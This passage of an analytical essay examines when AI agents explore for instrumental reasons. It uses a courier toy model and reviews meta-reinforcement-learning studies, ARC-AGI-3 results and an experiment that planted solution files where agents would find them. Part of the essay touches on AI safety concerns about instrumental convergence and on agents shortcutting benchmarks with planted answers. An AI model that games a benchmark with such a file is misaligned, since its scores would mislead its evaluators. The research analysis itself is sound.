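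Someone who thinks that the world's structure creates the pressure to explore can accept all of this, because their view doesn't require the pressure to exist everywhere. The courier's formula gave zero for some roads from the beginning. Branwen's conditions, the cliff and the watchful opponent show where the pressure is strong, where it is absent and where it works against exploring.

The reply is correct, but it makes the usefulness of exploring depend more on the agent than it may seem to. Memory and horizon were already as much about the agent as about the roads, and these cases add its prior, its attitude to risk and its membership of a fleet. The reply could also become untestable, because whenever a courier stays on the known road, a defender can suppose that it had a low enough prior. To test the claim, somebody must establish what the agent believes, or tell it the odds, before watching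 what it does.

Bostrom's thesis is about instrumental goals that are useful for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. Exploration seems to fit the part about final goals better than the part about situations. An agent with almost any goal would want the directory to three unmarked doors, but many situations contain nothing like it. Tarsney makes a related point about theorems on power. He says they give only limited support to instrumental convergence when they rest on substantial assumptions about the environment.

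These examples don't show that reasons to explore are rare, because we can't tell from them how often agents meet each kind of situation. In many of them, the agent still has a reason to learn, but should do it differently. The courier that should not risk the cliff should pay more for a map, the fleet should send a scout, and the player who must not be seen looking would gain by looking in secret. The agent has no reason to learn only in narrower cases, such as when it already has the answer, would forget it before using it, or would act the same way whatever the answer was.

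## Does training on reward alone produce exploration?

Many situations give an agent a reason to learn something, but a trained agent will act on it only if training has produced a policy that does. Suppose the courier's makers train it in thousands of towns, with ten trips in each, and score it on its total earnings with no exploration bonus. The second road is good in half the towns, so trying it first earns an average of 77 over the ten trips, as before, while staying on the known road earns 60. If training finds the highest-scoring policy, the courier will explore.

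This is an example of *meta-reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent on many related tasks so that it learns to adapt within each new one. The agent does not know which version of the task it faces, but the version stays the same for several attempts, or *episodes*, and the agent remembers the earlier ones. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the result as an implicit need to explore. The agent gets no reward for information itself, but it has to learn about its current task quickly to score well in the later episodes.

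Two research groups introduced the approach in November 2016. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of past events from each step to the next. The network received its last action and reward along with each new observation. The summary carried over between episodes and was reset only when the task changed. The training algorithm adjusted the network's connections to raise its reward over the whole run of episodes.

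The researchers tested the network on *bandit* problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms, each with a fixed but unknown chance of giving a reward of 1. With ten arms and 100 pulls, the network's average total reward was 83.5, compared with 49.9 for random choice. An approximation of the Gittins index, which is the optimal rule when the pulls go on forever and later ones count for less, averaged 82.8. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network averaged 438.9 and the Gittins approximation 463.7. The same kind of network matched the Gittins rule when the researchers trained it to imitate that rule's choices, so it could carry out a better policy than the one it had learned from reward.

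Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a similar network on 20,000 two-armed bandits with 100 pulls each. They then froze its connections, so that it could learn about a new bandit only through its memory. The network did better than two standard exploration rules, though not as well as the Gittins index. When they stopped feeding it its rewards, it did no better than chance. They stress that the learned procedure fits the training tasks and can explore in its own way.

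Besides reward, Wang and colleagues trained this network with a term that favours randomness in its actions, and reduced that term to zero by the end. Such a term keeps a network trying different arms while it is still learning what to do with the results, though it doesn't reward the network for gaining information.

### A language model trained on random play

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, hypothesised that an agent trained only to maximise reward will explore if its environment repeats, it remembers what happened, and its training credits early actions with later rewards. They tested this on a language model by removing these conditions one at a time.

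The agent was Llama 3.2 3B, a small open language model from Meta, trained by deep Q-learning. In this method, a network learns to estimate the total reward that will follow each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The model read a running record of actions, observations and rewards. The two tasks were a three-armed bandit with one pull per episode and Frozen Lake, a small grid on which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The reward for reaching the goal in t steps was 1/t, so shorter routes earned more.

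After each episode, the arms or the grid had a 1 in n chance of changing, so each task lasted n episodes on average. Rentschler and Roberts call the run of episodes on one task a *block*. They rescaled the scores so that random actions earn 0 and an oracle given the answer earns 1. Memory is the length of the record the model could read, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Mean block length | Memory (tokens) | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
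|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| 30 | 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 30 | 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 30 | 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 30 | 32 | −0.052 | not reported |

Scores fell to about zero when the task changed after every episode or when the memory was too short. Frozen Lake needed a longer memory because its episodes take up more of the record.

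Rentschler and Roberts set the discount between episodes to zero, so that training credited an action only with the reward from its own episode. They had expected exploration to disappear, but the score hardly changed in the bandit, and in Frozen Lake it fell from 0.670 to 0.408, still well above random.

The bandit result is puzzling because a model that values only the next pull has no reason to give up reward for information. Rentschler and Roberts base their explanation on Thompson sampling, another name for the posterior sampling that Branwen described for fleets of agents. An agent's random guesses about the value of an arm it has rarely tried vary widely, so that arm sometimes gets the highest guess and the agent pulls it.

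A neural network would normally estimate the average reward instead of drawing a random guess. But Rentschler and Roberts suggest that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can produce something like a random draw because its output depends on many details of a long record. They call this *pseudo-Thompson sampling*. As evidence, they report that when they ran the model many times on the same arms, with different random records in its memory, its choices varied a lot between runs at first and became more consistent as it gained experience.

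A model without such randomness could behave the same way. If an arm gave a reward on an early pull in one run but not in another, a purely greedy model would choose differently in the two runs, and its choices would converge as evidence built up. Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge that they have not established the mechanism theoretically. Even if they are right about it, the variation in the model's estimates would only happen to produce useful information, and the model would not be choosing arms to get that information.

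### How much the scores reveal

Rentschler and Roberts mainly use reward as evidence that an agent explores, because an agent that does not explore should get stuck with whatever it finds first. Results from Duan and colleagues in 2016 give some reason to doubt this inference. They tested a purely greedy rule, which always pulls the arm with the best record so far. With ten arms and 100 pulls, it earned 77.1, more than four fifths of the way from random choice to the Gittins index. With five arms and ten pulls, the greedy rule and the Gittins index both earned 6.6.

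The greedy rule does so well because its initial estimate gives every arm an even chance of giving a reward. When an arm fails, its estimate drops below that of the untried arms, so the rule switches to one of those, even though it doesn't take the value of information into account. Rentschler and Roberts compared their model with Thompson sampling and with a rule that sometimes chooses at random, but not with a purely greedy rule, which was the comparison they most needed.

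The falls to zero also don't show whether the model stopped exploring. When the arms change after every pull, nothing an agent has learned can help it, so every policy scores about 0 on average, whether it explores constantly or never. The same is true for an agent that forgets each result before it can use it. The scores confirm only that exploration is useless without repetition and memory.

Rentschler and Roberts also recorded where the model went on one Frozen Lake grid over ten runs. In the first three episodes of a block, the model spent 85% of its time on the starting square and the one next to it, and 9% in holes. From the eighth episode on, it spent 73% of its time on those two squares, almost none in holes and 2% at the goal. They interpret this record as wide exploration followed by a focused route. The model clearly learned from its falls, but its early movements covered so little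 ground that it is less clear whether it was looking for information. In some runs it never found the goal, and in others it found the goal early by chance and stopped exploring.

The model also didn't have to collect its own training data. Rentschler and Roberts generated all of it in advance by choosing actions uniformly at random. Random actions soon cover three arms, and on a small grid they reach the goal often enough for the model to learn from them. They would have been almost no help to the hospital robot that needed 20 correct turns in a row. The reward contained no exploration bonus, but random exploration supplied all the data, so the paper's title leaves out a large part of what produced the result.

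The researchers also filled the model's memory with a record of random actions before each test, but did not specify whether that record came from the task the model was about to face. If it did, some of the exploration was already done before the model made its first choice. The model's erratic first choices suggest that the record did not come from that task.

The Frozen Lake comparison withstands these objections best. The model scored 0.670 when training credited its actions with rewards from later episodes, and 0.408 when it didn't. The most likely explanation is that the version with this credit took actions early in a block that led to more reward later, as an agent exploring for instrumental reasons would. This gives some support to the claim that training on reward alone can produce exploration, at least on small tasks where somebody supplies varied experience. A more direct test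 would make an agent choose between an action that gives a reward now and one that gives less reward but is informative.

### When exploring first means losing reward

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, designed a bandit in which exploring means giving up immediate reward. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.5, so the agent learns nothing by pulling it. The average reward across the other arms is 0, but the best of them usually gives more than 0.5. An agent with 100 pulls should therefore accept less reward early to look for that arm.

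Norman and Clune used RL² to train agents on total reward. In four of five training runs, the agent learned to pull only the first arm and earned exactly 50. The average over all five runs was 56.1, while Thompson sampling earned 123.3. When the first arm paid 0 instead, so that the agent lost no reward by trying other arms, the same method learned to explore and scored well.

Exploring is the best way to maximise total reward in this bandit, but it lowers reward until the agent has also learned to exploit what it finds. An untrained courier that tries the second road does not yet know how to use the result. If it then chooses a road at random, with equal probability, on each of the nine remaining trips, its total reward over all ten averages 54.5, which is less than the 60 it could get by staying on the known road. Training therefore makes it try the second road less often. Trying that road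 would increase total reward only if the courier then chose the better road on more than about 62% of later trips, but it can learn to do that only by trying the road and seeing what follows. It may stop exploring before it has learned enough.

The same thing happened in two harder settings. In the first, the agent moved blindly around a grid where only a third of the hidden reward locations were positive, and it had to return to a good one more than three times to make up for the search. Agents trained on total reward with RL² and a related method, VariBAD, learned to move very little. In the second, the agent walked through a maze with three objects, each giving +1 with 30% probability and −1 otherwise. Agents trained with the same two methods spun on the spot and earned exactly 0 in every run, although ideal behaviour would have earned up to 0.64.

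A third method, HyperX, adds a bonus for novel states and reduces it to zero over the course of training. It also did badly, with 0.07 in the maze and −0.2 on the dark grid, where its agents moved more than the others but mostly over squares they had already visited. A temporary novelty bonus is therefore not a general remedy, because it helps agents that have no reward to learn from, and these agents had plenty of reward, from which they learned to stay put.

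Norman and Clune's own method trains two policies. The exploiting policy is trained to earn as much reward as possible in one episode, using a record of earlier episodes. The exploring policy produces that record and gets credit when the exploiting policy then does better than before. Training therefore no longer penalises exploration for the reward it gives up. After training, Norman and Clune choose the number of exploring episodes that gives the highest total reward, and use the exploiting policy for the rest. This method earned 127.7 in the bandit, 0.47 in the maze, and 2.0 on the dark grid, where the best other method earned 0.2.

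The exploring policy's reward is close to the value of information, measured from experience rather than calculated. The policy gets no reward for novelty or surprise as such. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that good exploration does not require a reward for curiosity, but shows that a designer may have to train exploration separately from earning reward. A drawback of separate training is that the exploring policy ignores penalties, and Norman and Clune warn that a robot chef trying a new recipe might make mistakes that endanger people.

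Rentschler and Roberts's results are compatible with this failure because agents gave up little by exploring in their tasks. Their bandit had no safe arm, so an agent sacrificed nothing by trying an unfamiliar one at the start, and failing on Frozen Lake earned 0 instead of a penalty. Q-learning may also have helped, since it values an action as if the agent will make the best estimated choice afterwards, even if the agent would not yet do so. A language model may also begin training already able to repeat an action that worked. Training a language model on Norman and Clune's bandit would show whether either advantage is enough to prevent this failure.

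The problem may affect larger systems too. Norman and Clune point to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which adapts to complex new tasks in a way its developers compare with human learning. The developers reported that it always maximised its reward in the current episode, so it may depend on tasks in which exploring doesn't require giving up reward.

### What such training leaves behind

Even if training produces a courier that tries the second road in every new town, its makers still don't know why. The courier may calculate that the trial is worthwhile, it may just have a habit of starting with an unfamiliar road, or it may have come to value new roads for their own sake.

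Norman and Clune's agents explore for a fixed number of episodes (two on the dark grid), however much the first one reveals, so at least the timing of their exploration is something like a habit. Norman and Clune think that with enough computing power and a suitable sequence of tasks, their method could produce intrinsic motivations such as "an analogue of curiosity".

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes thinking about such outcomes with a behavioural selection model. In this model, training selects a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. How likely the pattern was before training also matters. In towns where the second road is always worth trying, a courier averages 77 whether it calculates, follows a habit or likes new roads. Because the reward is the same in all three cases, the outcome depends on which pattern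 was most likely at the start and which was easiest to learn.

A trait can also spread without contributing to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a simulation in which reward depended only on the hidden quality of each action. Actions could also have a second trait, which did not affect reward but was correlated with quality. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. Training could not produce the trait if no action had it to begin with.

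Exploration may follow the same pattern, though this is an inference. If it does, a liking for novelty could become more common during training because it tends to accompany successful attempts. But training could not produce exploration in a model that never tried anything new. Some language models, like the one that learned to retrieve passages, start with plenty of variety in their behavior.

The variety of training tasks may also matter. Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). They predict that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model, in which reward-seeking reasoning can come to dominate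 even from a very low starting probability if training is diverse enough.

Extending this prediction to exploration is again an inference. Varied training should favour skill at exploring over a memorised route, because the skill helps in any building with an unknown layout and the route helps in only one. But it might equally favour a liking for new places, which also works in many buildings. To favour working out whether exploring is useful over such a liking, the training has to include environments where exploring is useless and the agent can tell.

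Suppose that in half of the courier's training towns the second road yields only 5 or 0, and the courier knows this. A courier that calculates will skip the trial there and earn 60, while one that always tries new roads will average 56.5. Across all the towns, the calculating courier averages 68.5 and the other averages 66.75. Training favours the courier that calculates, but by less than 3%, so a liking for new roads might last a long time if it was much more likely than calculation at the start. A margin this small is a good reason for the humility that the forum writer Puria (2026) urges, in *Puria's Shortform*, about predicting the effects of training changes that target a model's motivations.

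The courier's behavior in those towns would not show whether it has a habit or a value either, since both lead to the same useless trial. The difference should appear in situations the courier never met in training. If a new road lay behind a locked gate and the key were for sale, a courier that valued new roads would have a reason to buy it. A courier that only had a habit of turning onto unfamiliar roads would probably drive past.

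## Do current AI agents explore when a task requires it?

Training on reward alone produced some exploration on slot machines and small grids. Today's language-model agents have had far longer and more varied training, and they often work in environments that nobody has described to them. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions in AI reasoning, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which a model scores almost nothing unless it explores.

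### Games without instructions

Each of the 135 games shows a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the rules are or what counts as winning. The model's instructions say only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, so it has to try a key to see what happens.

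The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the designers made investigation necessary. They left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go" because these would have let a player rely on general knowledge. They aimed for levels that random play would solve at most once in 10,000 attempts, though they accepted lucky wins on a game's easy first level. They kept only games that at least two of ten newcomers could finish.

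An agent's score on a level depends on how many actions it took compared with a typical person who completed that level:

level score = (person's actions / agent's actions)²

If the person needed 20 actions, an agent that also needs 20 scores 100%, and one that needs 30 scores 44%. An agent that needs fewer than 20 can score slightly more than 100%, up to a cap. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

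The formula counts actions that gather information the same as actions that carry out a plan. A model that tried every button out of curiosity would lose marks for each unnecessary press. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore a good test of instrumental exploration but a poor test of curiosity. Low scores are harder to interpret, because the model may have failed to investigate, misinterpreted the results or failed to retain them.

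### From under 1% to 100%

When the games came out, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the highest of four leading models. Poor perception was not always the reason for low scores. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with software that supplied a hand-made strategy, though in another game it scored 0% even with the software. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the newer model scored 30.2% in July.

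In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra almost completed the ARC-AGI-3 test, but only when it had access to its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its task. With the standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote for itself. The other harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between turns and compressed the record when it grew long.

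| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With notes only, Astra mostly scored higher at higher effort settings, apart from an odd result at the lowest. With its reasoning preserved, it did about equally well at every setting. It also used 49% fewer tokens on the games it solved both ways, presumably because it didn't have to repeat earlier reasoning. The Decoder reported a similar improvement for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% when the harness discarded its reasoning after each action and 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with the reasoning retained.

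Constantin's claim in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) seems only half right. The second harness used general memory features, not hints about the games, so the model still had to do the exploring. People who play the games can also remember their own thoughts.

Astra, run at maximum effort with its reasoning preserved, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more exploratory actions than people, even in games the systems could solve. In a separate run with coding tools, Astra wrote programs for a maze game with moving guards, including one that compared predictions with later observations.

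Other models have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November scores of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. Astra's score also came with a harness of the second kind, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. Some recent models are still far behind. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%, although they scored 94.5% and 89% on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles that provide all the evidence at the start. The games are harder in other ways too, but a model that reasons well from the evidence it is given can evidently still do badly when it has to gather the evidence first.

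The best current agents therefore explore when they have no other way to win, at least in games with fixed rules and a definite end. Some of this may come from practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the possibility that training on similar puzzles explains part of Opus 5's gain. The ARC Prize Foundation had seen signs of such training on its earlier tests, when Gemini 3 matched numbers to the right colours in a puzzle without being told the code. A model with enough practice might begin every new game with a routine that usually works, such as pressing each key once, without working out why that is worthwhile.

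### Agents that pass over the answer

In ordinary work, an agent usually starts with a plan, and its most useful discovery may be something it wasn't looking for. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to such discoveries by leaving complete solutions where agents would come across them. In Terminal-Bench, a set of Linux command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, they put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents run errands through simulated apps, they added a command described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

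| Test | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |

The ranges cover three models: OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the researchers had trained further. An agent "saw" the solution if the file name or the command's description appeared on its screen, and "used" the solution if it later entered a command that mentioned it. An agent that saw solution.sh in a list of files therefore counted as having seen the solution, even though it had not yet seen the file's contents.

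Engländer and colleagues conclude that the agents lack *environmental curiosity*, which they define as the capability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. This differs from intrinsic curiosity. On AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b solves about 40% of tasks unaided, and one extra command would have given it the answer to any task. Even an agent that cared only about finishing its tasks would have had an excellent reason to enter that command, so ignoring it is a failure of instrumental exploration, whether or not the agent is curious.

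More reasoning made gpt-oss-120b use the solution more often in two of the three tests. Between its lowest and highest reasoning settings, the rate rose from 11% to 37% of runs on Terminal-Bench and from 0.8% to 17.4% on SWE-Bench, but it stayed close to zero on AppWorld. Giving the model a file editor on SWE-Bench lowered the rate from 17.4% to 11.3% in one agent program and from 16.0% to 8.4% in another, although the model completed more tasks. The researchers conjecture that an agent with a dedicated editor starts editing instead of looking around.

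Instructions made some difference. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23% of runs with a basic prompt, 29% when the prompt told it to explore first, 30% when the prompt also told it to be curious, and 37% when the prompt told it to investigate every file it discovered. The Terminal-Bench figures in the table come from that last prompt, so in more than half of the runs in which gpt-oss-120b saw the file, it didn't open it despite being told to. The same prompt also produced the best results on the unmodified tasks, 44.5% against 40% for the basic prompt.

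Narrow training reduced the use of planted solutions. The researchers trained some copies of Command A Reasoning on AppWorld tasks and others on a broader range of command-line jobs. The narrowly trained copies used the planted command on AppWorld in 3.7% of runs, and the broadly trained copies in 6.3%. On the unmodified test, the narrowly trained copies solved more tasks at the first attempt (43.8% against 34.7%) but slightly fewer when they had ten attempts (62.0% against 64.3%). This suggests they had fewer approaches to try. The researchers also tried three ways of training agents to use the solutions they discovered, but none worked.

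### Why an agent might ignore a solution

Engländer and colleagues had a language model read the agents' reasoning in the three turns after the agents saw a solution that they never used. The model found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, although a file called solution.sh could make an agent think that using it would be cheating. For gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, the reasoning did not mention the file in 50% of these cases, mentioned it without any plan to open it in 45%, and stated that the agent preferred its own approach in 5%. On SWE-Bench, the reasoning did not mention the file in 97% of cases.

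Written reasoning can leave things out, and the researchers had no separate category for reluctance to cheat. Better evidence comes from a version in which they named the file README.md, which an honest agent has no reason to avoid. The rate of use was 37.5%, almost the same as before.

The results fit better with the agent failing to see that the file was useful. Researchers interrupted gpt-oss-120b when it first saw the file and asked it to reflect on whether anything it had observed could be relevant. Its rate of using the file rose from 37% to 53%, although they gave it no special permission to do so. When told outright to run the file, it did so in 95% of runs, but that instruction would also have removed any reluctance to use the file without permission.

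The results are weaker evidence about curiosity. An agent that strongly liked new things might have opened the file just to see what was in it, so the low rates count somewhat against such a drive. But an agent without that drive would also have opened the file if it had recognised what the file was for.

Using the information could also take effort. When the researchers encrypted the planted solution and left a guide to decrypting it, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in only 20% of runs. It completed 38% of the tasks, compared with 44.5% when no solution was planted, perhaps because the decryption distracted it. All the models in these experiments are much weaker than Astra, so the rates may not predict well what the best current agents would do.

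### Training a model to look first

An agent can also go wrong by acting on what it already believes before it knows enough about its environment. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this *premature exploitation* in *Look Before You Leap*. They placed models in three text-based worlds: a household, a world of science experiments and a crafting game with hidden recipes. The models' only task was to gather as much useful information as they could in up to 100 steps. The researchers had listed what a good explorer should discover in each world, such as places, objects and what the objects can do, and measured how much of the list each model covered.

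Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5%, GPT-4.1 covered 49.3%, and Qwen3-4B, a small open model, covered 28.5%. After training on task reward alone, Qwen3-4B covered 18.8%. The same training reduced the coverage of another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 22.2% to 12.6%. In the science world, that model stopped after about 7 steps on average, down from 63 before training.

Task reward does not necessarily destroy exploration. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's success in the household from 54% to 94% without a separate exploration period, so exploring first can't have been of much use there. The model resembles the courier trained only in towns where the second road is good. When Ye and colleagues moved objects, changed what actions required and added distractions, the task-trained model did much worse, and models also trained to explore held up better.

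The researchers compared training that rewarded completed tasks, training that rewarded coverage of the list, and a mix that alternated between the two, with five task attempts for each exploratory one. Qwen3-4B's average success across the three worlds was as follows.

| Reward in training | Going straight to the task | Exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
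| Coverage only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 77.2% | 79.5% |

A period of exploration helped only the versions whose training had rewarded coverage. The other versions' notes were useless or slightly harmful. Rewarding coverage also doubled the model's success at tasks it had not been rewarded for, so this training must have taught it more than to seek out new places. In failed attempts, the task-only version had a repetition rate of 63.4% and never recovered from an error, while the mixed version had a repetition rate of 24.9% and a recovery rate of 20.1%.

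The coverage reward depends on the researchers' list, which in effect defines for the model what is worth finding. Norman and Clune's exploring policy needed no such list.

### What agents know about a place afterwards

Exploring is useful only if the agent retains what it finds. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used a method they call Task2Quiz. They built 30 text-based environments with 3 to 20 rooms each and gave agents 224 tasks, chosen to take them through the rooms and into contact with the objects. They then asked 1,967 questions about where things were, which rooms connected and in what direction, which key fitted which lock, and hidden properties, such as whether a box was locked. If the agent had never done what was needed to find out, the correct reply was that it could not answer.

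GPT-5.1 completed 68.8% of the tasks and answered 50.2% of the quiz questions correctly. Qwen3-32B completed only 34.4% of the tasks but answered 58.6% of the questions correctly. Liu and colleagues reasonably infer that task success is a poor measure of what an agent knows. However, the quiz is also a poor measure of how much an agent has discovered, because an agent that never left the first room could get almost full marks by replying that it couldn't answer. Qwen3-32B may have done well partly because it had seen less.

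The agents scored lowest on hidden properties, between 27% and 47%, compared with 55% to 68% for locations. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of proactive exploration. This is hard to accept because the marking scheme doesn't require an agent to know what it never investigated. An agent that never tries the lid of a box loses a mark only if it then claims to know whether the box is locked. The low scores are at least as much evidence of guessing or faulty memory.

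Liu and colleagues' comparison of memory systems is more informative. GLM-4.6 completed 61.2% of the tasks when it kept the full record of what it had done, but only 39.3% to 51.3% when one of three programs stored and retrieved memories for it. The other two models in the comparison also completed most tasks with the full record. Liu and colleagues suggest that summaries lose the small details an agent later needs.

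### Forced and optional exploration

Some agents work out the rules of an unknown game in half the moves a person needs, while others don't use a labelled answer they come across. The tasks differ in whether the agent can act sensibly without exploring. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent can't form a plan until it has learned something about the game. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b already has methods that succeed 44.5% of the time, and it has to notice that a better option has appeared.

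When its instructions told it to run the planted file, gpt-oss-120b completed 82% of the tasks, so the information was highly valuable in both settings. But nothing in Terminal-Bench made the agent stop and compare the file with its plan, whereas the researchers' question about relevance did so to some extent.

Differences in ability presumably matter too, but Astra and gpt-oss-120b faced different tests, so we can't tell from their results how much. The comparison between reasoning settings is more reliable because it uses the same trained model throughout. In that comparison, the use of planted solutions on Terminal-Bench more than tripled from one setting to another. Running the same test on Astra would help show whether stronger models still overlook useful things when they have a workable plan.

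The effect of memory is clearest in ARC-AGI-3, where preserving Astra's reasoning raised its score by 36 to 80 percentage points on the same games. Rentschler and Roberts's much smaller model also scored about zero when its memory was too short. Forgetting is less likely to explain why agents passed over the planted solutions, because they did so in the turns immediately after seeing them.

### Reasoning, habit or drive

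None of these experiments shows whether an agent explores because it calculates that exploring will help, out of habit, or because it values new things. Astra used few moves, which suggests it had no strong liking for novelty, but it could have had a liking that it set aside in order to win. It also wrote programs to check its predictions, which looks like reasoning, though writing such programs could itself be a habit. Ye and colleagues showed that training can increase exploration, but not whether their models would keep exploring when it was no longer useful.

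An experimenter could separate these explanations by starting with one model and varying trained curiosity and the value of information independently. The courier's choice of roads would be enough for a first attempt. Several copies of the model would get the same number of practice deliveries in the same towns. Some would be rewarded only for their earnings, and others would also get a bonus for every new road, useful or not. Since the coverage reward made Qwen3-4B better at tasks, the experimenter would have to check that all the copies explore equally well when told to. Otherwise a difference in skill could look like a difference in curiosity.

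The experimenter would then tell every copy the odds, so that nobody could explain its choices by an unusual prior, and change only what the known road pays. The second road would always be equally unfamiliar and equally likely to pay 10 or 0. If the known road pays k, where k is at most 10, then over ten trips the two plans earn on average:

try the second road first: 50 + 4.5k

stay on the known road: 10k

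A copy that cares only about its earnings should therefore explore when k is below about 9.1. If it has just one trip, it should take the second road only when k is below 5. Suppose the bonus has left another copy with a real liking for new roads, so that seeing one for the first time is worth 2 units of earnings to it. That copy should explore at higher values of k than the first copy.

| Why the courier tries the second road | One trip: tries it if k is below | Ten trips: tries it if k is below |
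|---|---|---|
| To increase its earnings | 5 | 9.1 |
| To increase its earnings, and because it values new roads at 2 | 7 | 9.5 |
| From a fixed habit | no limit | no limit |

Liking new roads moves the limit by 2 for one trip, but by less than 0.4 for ten. If the known road pays 6 and there are ten trips, all three couriers explore, so their motives can't be inferred from their behaviour. Games that can be won only by investigating have the same problem. Curiosity should be easiest to detect where information is worth little. To detect the effect of the world, the best test should be to compare k = 6 with k = 10 in copies that never received the bonus.

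A courier that enjoys gambling would also take the second road too often on a single trip. The experimenter could detect this by offering a familiar road that gives a reward of 10 or 0 at random each day, so the courier learns nothing by driving it. A courier that enjoys gambling would like this road just as much, but so would one that likes surprise.

Habits can also be more flexible than the one in the table. Training might leave a courier with the rule "explore if there are many trips", which would look like calculation in most towns. The experimenter should therefore change the value of information in a way that never occurred in training, such as by announcing that landslides and repairs will reset the second road every night. If the known road yields 6, trying the second road is then a mistake however many trips remain. A courier that follows the rule will still try it when there are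 many trips left, while one that can work out the value of exploring will stay on the known road.

The planted solutions suggest one more variation. In half of the trials, the experimenter would offer the courier an accurate map for a small price. In the other half, the depot would include the map, at the same price and without comment, in a long list of things for sale. If the courier buys the map only when someone offers it, then it values the information but fails to notice the map in the list.

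## What the environment lets us predict about instrumental behaviour

Someone predicting an agent's behaviour can rarely run an experiment like that first. They may have only the agent's score on a curiosity test and a description of the environment it will work in. A small addition to the courier example shows when each is the better predictor.

The known road again pays 6, and the new road pays 10 or 0 with equal probability. Let b be a one-time bonus, in units of earnings, for how much the courier values trying the new road for its own sake. It is negative for a courier that dislikes unfamiliar roads. Over n trips, the earlier comparison becomes 5 + 8(n − 1) + b against 6n, so the courier explores if

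2n − 3 + b > 0

On a single trip, only a courier with b above 1 explores. With two or more trips, a courier with b = 0, which has no interest in new roads, also explores. Even a courier with an aversion of 5 explores if it has five or more trips.

Suppose b varies evenly from −5 to 5 across a large fleet.

| Number of trips | A courier explores if b is above | Share of the fleet that explores |
|---|---|---|
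| 1 | 1 | 40% |
| 2 | −1 | 60% |
| 3 | −3 | 80% |
| 5 | −7 | 100% |

An observer has to know a courier's b to predict its choice when it makes a single trip, but knowing the roads is enough when it makes five. A curiosity trait determines what an agent does near the threshold, where the other reasons for and against exploring almost balance.

Tests of curiosity tend to offer information of little use, such as facts about Brazilian football. If a tester gives each courier one trip, 60% of the fleet will stay on the known road. The tester can correctly conclude that these couriers have little curiosity, but should not expect them to stay on that road when they have ten trips, because what they learn on one trip can help them on later ones. A low-stakes test can therefore underpredict exploration where information is more useful.

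The test can also be wrong in the other direction. A courier with b = 2 takes the new road on its single trip. But if it has ten trips ahead and a bad road would wreck the courier, it loses 10 on average by trying the road, so it will avoid it.

Larger payments reduce the trait's effect on behaviour, much as more trips do. If every payment were 100 times as large, a courier with a bonus of 50 would not take the new road when it had only one trip to make, and a courier with an aversion of 50 would take it when it had two.

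These results depend on the bonus being fixed in size and given only once. A courier might instead find a road more interesting when more money depends on it. Or the town might have an endless supply of new roads, with a bonus for each. A courier with b above 5 would then never stop trying new roads, even after finding one that pays 10, and its curiosity would cost it more the longer it worked.

### Environments that favour the same choice for most goals

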